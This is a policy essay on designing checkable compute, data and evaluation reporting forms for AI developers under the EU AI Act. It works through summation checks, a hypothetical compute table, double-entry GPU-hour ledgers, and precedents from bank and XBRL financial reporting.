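*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a report by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses steps that need less new equipment. Regulators can check whether the hardware formula and the formula based on parameters and tokens give similar results. They can also protect whistleblowers and monitor large clusters of chips. Cloud companies might be able to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its models or data. This would be especially useful for checking developers that rent their chips, because the cloud company keeps its own records and bills for the same hours.

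Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start relatively soon, but Baker and colleagues conclude that much of the technology still has to be built or properly tested. They also warn that inspections could expose trade secrets or give too much power to whoever runs them, and they recommend monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

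## Writing a reporting form that can be checked

A regulator could ask AI developers for more checkable figures without waiting for new inspection technology. Outsiders could test 731 breakdowns from CDP's form because CDP asked every oil company for a total and its parts in the same way. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for several totals but not for their parts. A better form would include both, along with details that testers otherwise have to guess, such as the rounding unit and the number of runs.

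### Lines for compute, data and evaluations

| | Compute | Data | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | GPU-hours and FLOP for all work on the model | Tokens seen in training | Correct answers out of all answers |
| Parts | Each training stage, experiments, and a named "other" line | Size of each source and passes over it | Items and correct answers in each category; refusals and timeouts |
| Second route to the total | Records from each data centre | Training steps × tokens per step | Items × runs |
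| Boundary, in words | Start and end dates, and any work left out | Whether sizes are before or after filtering and removing duplicates | Model version, set of items, and help from other models |
| Units and precision | Type of chip, and rounding unit of each figure | Tokenizer, and rounding unit of each figure | Scoring rule, and number of runs |
| Origin | Measured, or calculated from another line | Logged during training, or planned | How many versions the developer tested before choosing this one |

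The compute total should be defined as broadly as possible, so that readers can subtract line items to get any narrower figure they want. If a form covers only the final training run, readers can't work out how much compute the experiments used.

The form should also separate "other" from "unexplained difference". An "other" line covers small activities that the developer measured and can name. The unexplained difference is what remains after the developer subtracts every named line from an independently recorded total. If one line covers both, a developer can hide a gap in it.

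The form also needs a rule for blank cells. US bank regulators use about 2,500 formulas to check banks' quarterly reports. *Implementing XBRL Formulas*, a paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), explains that the software runs a formula only if every figure in it is present, so a blank cell prevents the check. To avoid this, the regulators first ask each bank about its size and recent events, such as mergers, and use the answers to determine which lines it must fill in. An AI form could similarly ask whether training started from an existing model's weights and, if it did, require a figure for the inherited compute.

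### A filled-in compute table

The hypothetical developer below trained a dense model with 30 billion parameters on H100 chips, using 12.0 trillion tokens in pre-training. The hours for each activity come from job logs. The total comes from data centre records, which show 2,146,000 GPU-hours at the developer's own site and 1,416,000 on a cloud company's bill.

| Line | GPU-hours (thousands) | FLOP (10²³) | FLOP calculated from | Counts towards EU threshold |
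|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,520 | 21.6 | Parameters and tokens | Yes |
| Training on long texts | 110 | 1.4 | Hours and utilisation | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 140 | 0.8 | Hours and utilisation | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 260 | 1.9 | Hours and utilisation | Yes |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1,430 | 13.1 | Hours and utilisation | No |
| Safety testing | 60 | 0.4 | Hours and utilisation | No |
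| Other (software tests) | 30 | 0.1 | Hours and utilisation | No |
| Unexplained difference | 12 | Unknown | | Unknown |
| Total | 3,562 | 39.3 | Sum of the known lines | |

The named activities add up to 3,550,000 GPU-hours. Rounding could explain a difference of up to 4,000 from the reported total, but the difference is 12,000, so the figures fail the summation test and the developer has to explain why. Perhaps some jobs ran without a project label. The gap matters little here, because even if all 12,000 hours had gone into training at 40% utilisation, they would have added less than 1% to the compute that counts towards the EU threshold.

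The pre-training line allows a product check. Its hours come from a log and its FLOP from parameters and tokens, and together they imply 395 trillion operations per second per chip, or 40% of the H100's peak. If the developer also reports that its own site's meters recorded 1,395 megawatt-hours for the chips, the reader can calculate that the chips drew an average of 650 watts, just under their 700-watt rating. Adding up the FLOP column can only catch typing errors, because the developer calculated that total from the lines above it, as the column on origins shows.

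The same table gives several compute totals. The three training lines come to 2.38 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the European Commission's cumulative figure is 2.57 × 10²⁴, and all the known work comes to 3.93 × 10²⁴.

### What automatic checks did to errors

In 2005, when about 8,200 US banks were filing quarterly Call Reports on their finances, regulators built their checks into the software banks used to prepare the reports. A bank then had to meet the requirements, or explain an exception, before it could send its report. The FFIEC, a council of those regulators, reported in *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006) that the share of data meeting the mathematical requirements rose from 70% to 100%. Analysts also finished each quarter's work in 41 days instead of 48.

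The 100% was nearly guaranteed, because banks had to fix their sums before filing. It shows that banks could make their figures add up, but not that they always corrected the right figure.

The SEC was less strict with listed companies. XBRL US, a consortium that includes filing agents and software companies, published free checking rules that took effect in January 2016. XBRL US (2016) reported that in the first quarter of that year, the largest companies had 70% fewer errors than a year earlier and smaller companies had 60% fewer. The rules checked for wrong signs and dates as well as figures that should have matched but didn't.

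XBRL US (2019) gives a longer record for wrong minus signs. These errors had been increasing, but began to fall as soon as draft rules were available in 2015, then levelled off from the third quarter of 2018. In October 2018, the SEC's system started warning companies about some errors, without rejecting their filings. There was no obvious further fall in wrong signs, but the warnings covered the signs of only eight items, compared with hundreds in the free rules. XBRL US was judging its own work and had no comparison group, so other improvements in filing may explain part of the early fall.

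Free rules and warnings also left many errors in place. XBRL US's own Data Quality Committee found the 34% error rate for SEC filings that XBRL International cites. Companies could easily have caught such errors by using the free rules before filing.

The evidence from journals is stronger because it includes a comparison group. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* found that errors fell faster in journals that adopted statcheck than in those that did not, including errors that changed whether a result was significant.

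But fewer errors do not necessarily make reports more useful. *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors* (Foshag, 2025) found no evidence that errors caught by the XBRL US rules left some investors at a greater disadvantage or made share prices less efficient. The main reason was that the errors had little to do with the precision of the important figures. An AI form should therefore concentrate its checks on figures that affect a decision, such as compute near a legal threshold.

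### Rejecting a report or recording its gap

A form that rejects any total that doesn't match its parts would remove most typing errors, but readers would no longer see the mismatches, which can warn them that a developer's other figures may contain mistakes. A developer in a hurry could also get the form accepted by changing whichever number is easiest to change.

The US Army's accounts show how large such balancing entries can be. The DoD Inspector General's *Army General Fund Adjustments Not Adequately Documented or Supported* (2016) found $6.5 trillion of inadequately supported adjustments in the year-end accounts for 2015. This total does not measure missing money, since the Army had only $282.6 billion in assets and the agency that compiled the accounts said that some adjustments were counted repeatedly. But some entries had forced the ledger to agree with another source when nobody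 had worked out which was right. Staff explained that one $9.5 billion entry, described as recording missiles and ammunition, was made so that the balance in one system would match the balance in another.

Auditors examined 194 year-end adjustments labelled as supported and found that 170 lacked adequate support. The Department of Defense's *Agency Financial Report* for 2025 still lists unsupported adjustments as a material weakness.

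A better design would warn the developer about a failed sum but accept the report if the developer lists the gap on its own line and explains it. The software could still reject missing units and blank cells, since an honest report doesn't need either. Warnings would remove many typing errors, so the remaining failures would be more likely to reflect real problems with the records. They would also help a dishonest developer make its figures add up, so a pass would show little more than that the developer had used the software.

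The form should specify which lines add up to which total. In US company filings, the company has to declare these relationships, and IAS Plus' *SEC staff issues communications to XBRL filers* reports that in July 2014 the SEC's staff had to remind finance chiefs to include them. The filing system can't reject a filing for a missing relationship the way it would for a syntax error (XBRL US, 2012), so a company could avoid a summation test by not declaring the sum.

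### Trade secrets and the length of the form

Each line added to the form allows another check but also reveals information to competitors. GPU-hours by stage would show how a developer divides its compute between pre-training and fine-tuning, and token counts by source would reveal much of how it put together its dataset.

Filing the full table confidentially with a regulator would protect these details and still allow every check. But outsiders would have to trust the regulator to run the checks, and a regulator with a small staff might not look at the table until something had gone wrong.

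The regulator or an independent checker could instead publish only the results of the check. For the filled-in table, it could state that the activities summed to 0.3% less than the total, that "other" made up 0.8%, and that the developer had measured all its GPU-hours. None of this reveals the split between stages. A bare "pass" would be much less useful, because readers could not tell whether "other" was 1% of the total or 40%.

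The best compromise is probably for the developer to publish the widest total, the boundary and the detailed check results, while the regulator holds the full table. The developer could release the table a year or two later, when its methods have lost much of their commercial value. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the table at the start. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so readers could later confirm that the released table is the original.

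A long form is a burden to complete, even when its contents are public. The Call Report had about 2,600 variables in 2005. US regulators have since asked for ways to streamline it, and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, welcomed the request. The AI form would be far shorter, but a small developer may not have logs that separate experiments from final training, so it should be able to enter an estimate and label it as one.

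### Itemised compute accounting

Casper and colleagues propose that developers send regulators an itemised compute report that an auditor can check. The report would list what the developer counted, how it estimated any figures, and why it left anything out. For instance, a developer could exempt the compute used to train a model to refuse criminal requests, but it would have to argue that this training reduced risks to society without making the model more capable. Developers would need to make this argument because they can present ordinary improvements as safety work.

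They would also have separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can keep one low by raising the other. For example, it could avoid using compute by paying people to write text instead of generating it with a model, which is cheaper but takes a lot of compute. Reporting both figures also helps auditors. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but an auditor can examine the bill.

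The main addition to the model form would be a written reason for each exemption, so that an auditor could question a boundary that makes every total add up but leaves out something important.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers a narrower count. According to Casper and colleagues, it would include only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation (repeating calculations to save memory) and discarded branches of development. They object that this would let developers omit much of their work. Both sides agree that developers should be able to use reasonable approximations.

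The Forum's position on recomputation has some official support, since the European Commission also lets developers leave it out. Its case for leaving out discarded branches is less convincing, because a developer that trains five versions and keeps the best has used all five to get its result. An itemised table would let readers calculate both totals, so the dispute would matter less to them, but lawmakers setting a threshold would still have to choose one.

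Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that helps several models. A company-wide ledger would at least include the compute used for that research.

### A double-entry ledger for compute

Double-entry bookkeeping records every amount twice, once for where it came from and once for where it went. Reichelstein, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *An Accounting Architecture for CO2-Statements*, an MIT working paper, apply it to tonnes of CO2. If a carmaker buys steel whose production emitted 100 tonnes, it records 100 tonnes as received from suppliers and 100 tonnes in its stock of materials. The tonnes then move through the accounts with the steel and leave the balance sheet when the carmaker sells the car. At every moment:

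CO2 in assets = CO2 liabilities + legacy CO2

The liabilities are all the emissions the company has caused directly or taken on from suppliers since the ledger began, minus any CO2 it has removed from the air. Legacy CO2, the part already charged to past years, enters the sum as a negative number. If the liabilities are 1,000 tonnes and the company has charged 700 to past years, it still holds 300 tonnes in its assets.

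A second identity links one year to the next:

emissions taken on = emissions charged to the year + change in CO2 held in assets

A developer could keep the same kind of ledger in GPU-hours. Suppose it starts the year with 3 million hours in unreleased models, uses 12 million more, and releases models that took 10 million. It must end the year with 5 million hours in unreleased models, and next year's ledger must start from that figure. To leave a million hours out of one model's report, the developer would have to put them in another account or omit them from the ledger, and a cloud bill could expose the omission.

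The ledger would add a check across models and years, which a form for a single model can't provide. The developer would also have to divide shared research between models so that the shares add up to the total. Reichelstein and colleagues point out that shifting emissions from one product to another doesn't lower a company's overall figure, unless its stock of unsold goods changes significantly.

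They also want suppliers to attach a "carbon tag" to each product, stating its emissions. A company that sells access to its model could similarly tell customers how much compute their requests used. A developer that bought synthetic data would then have its supplier's figure instead of its own estimate.

Compute differs from carbon because ten developers can start from the same trained model, and the European Commission's rules require each to count all of that model's compute. A ledger that counts every GPU-hour only once can't include these repeated counts, so inherited compute would need a separate line outside the balance.

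Reichelstein and colleagues expect adoption to be fairly cheap, because existing accounting software can handle the extra accounts. This is largely untested, as they knew of no company or government office that had published a proper climate balance sheet. Developers would probably object more to the secrets they could reveal than to the cost, since the balance for unreleased models would show competitors how much work was under way. Double entry also doesn't guarantee honesty, since WorldCom's fraudulent books balanced.

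### Running the checks and publishing corrections

The developer should run the checks first, using the same rules as the regulator. Before the Call Report changed, US regulators did not regularly give banks their checking formulas. Afterwards, the FDIC explains, banks and regulators used the same formulas, so a faulty one should give the same wrong result in both systems and be easier to find.

An independent group could then repeat the checks on whatever figures are public. XBRL US does this for company filings and lists the errors in a searchable public database. A similar group for AI could include developers, but it should also include people who use the figures and gain nothing when a developer passes the checks.

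Software can help with reports that don't follow the form. *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts emissions figures from companies' sustainability reports. Language models find the relevant pages and rebuild the tables, while fixed rules read the numbers and match each one to the original text. When the models could discuss the figures freely, they repeatedly replaced correct values with wrong ones. A person should therefore check any apparent failure against the original document.

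The checks should run whenever a developer releases a model or changes a reported figure, and once a year for a ledger. The rules will also need updating, and developers should have time to prepare for the changes. Pryde (2024), the head of XBRL US, writes that the organization's new rules usually take effect 60 to 90 days after approval. Until then, a flagged error serves as feedback on the rule and does not count against the company.

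Checkers should contact the developer before they publish a failed test. When researchers automatically posted statcheck's results online, some of the errors were false alarms. PsychOpen reports that the German Psychological Society objected to publishing the results without first checking them with the original authors. Two weeks would be enough for most developers to find a missing footnote or correct a typing error, and the checker could publish the developer's reply beside the result.

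A correction should replace the whole table, so that a new total never appears beside an old breakdown. Banks that amended a Call Report electronically had to resubmit all of it, according to the FFIEC, and an analyst reviewed the new version before it replaced the old one. An AI developer should also keep the earlier version online and give the date, the old and new figures, and the reason for the change. The labels for calculated figures would show what else needs correcting, such as an emissions figure calculated from incorrect pre-training hours.
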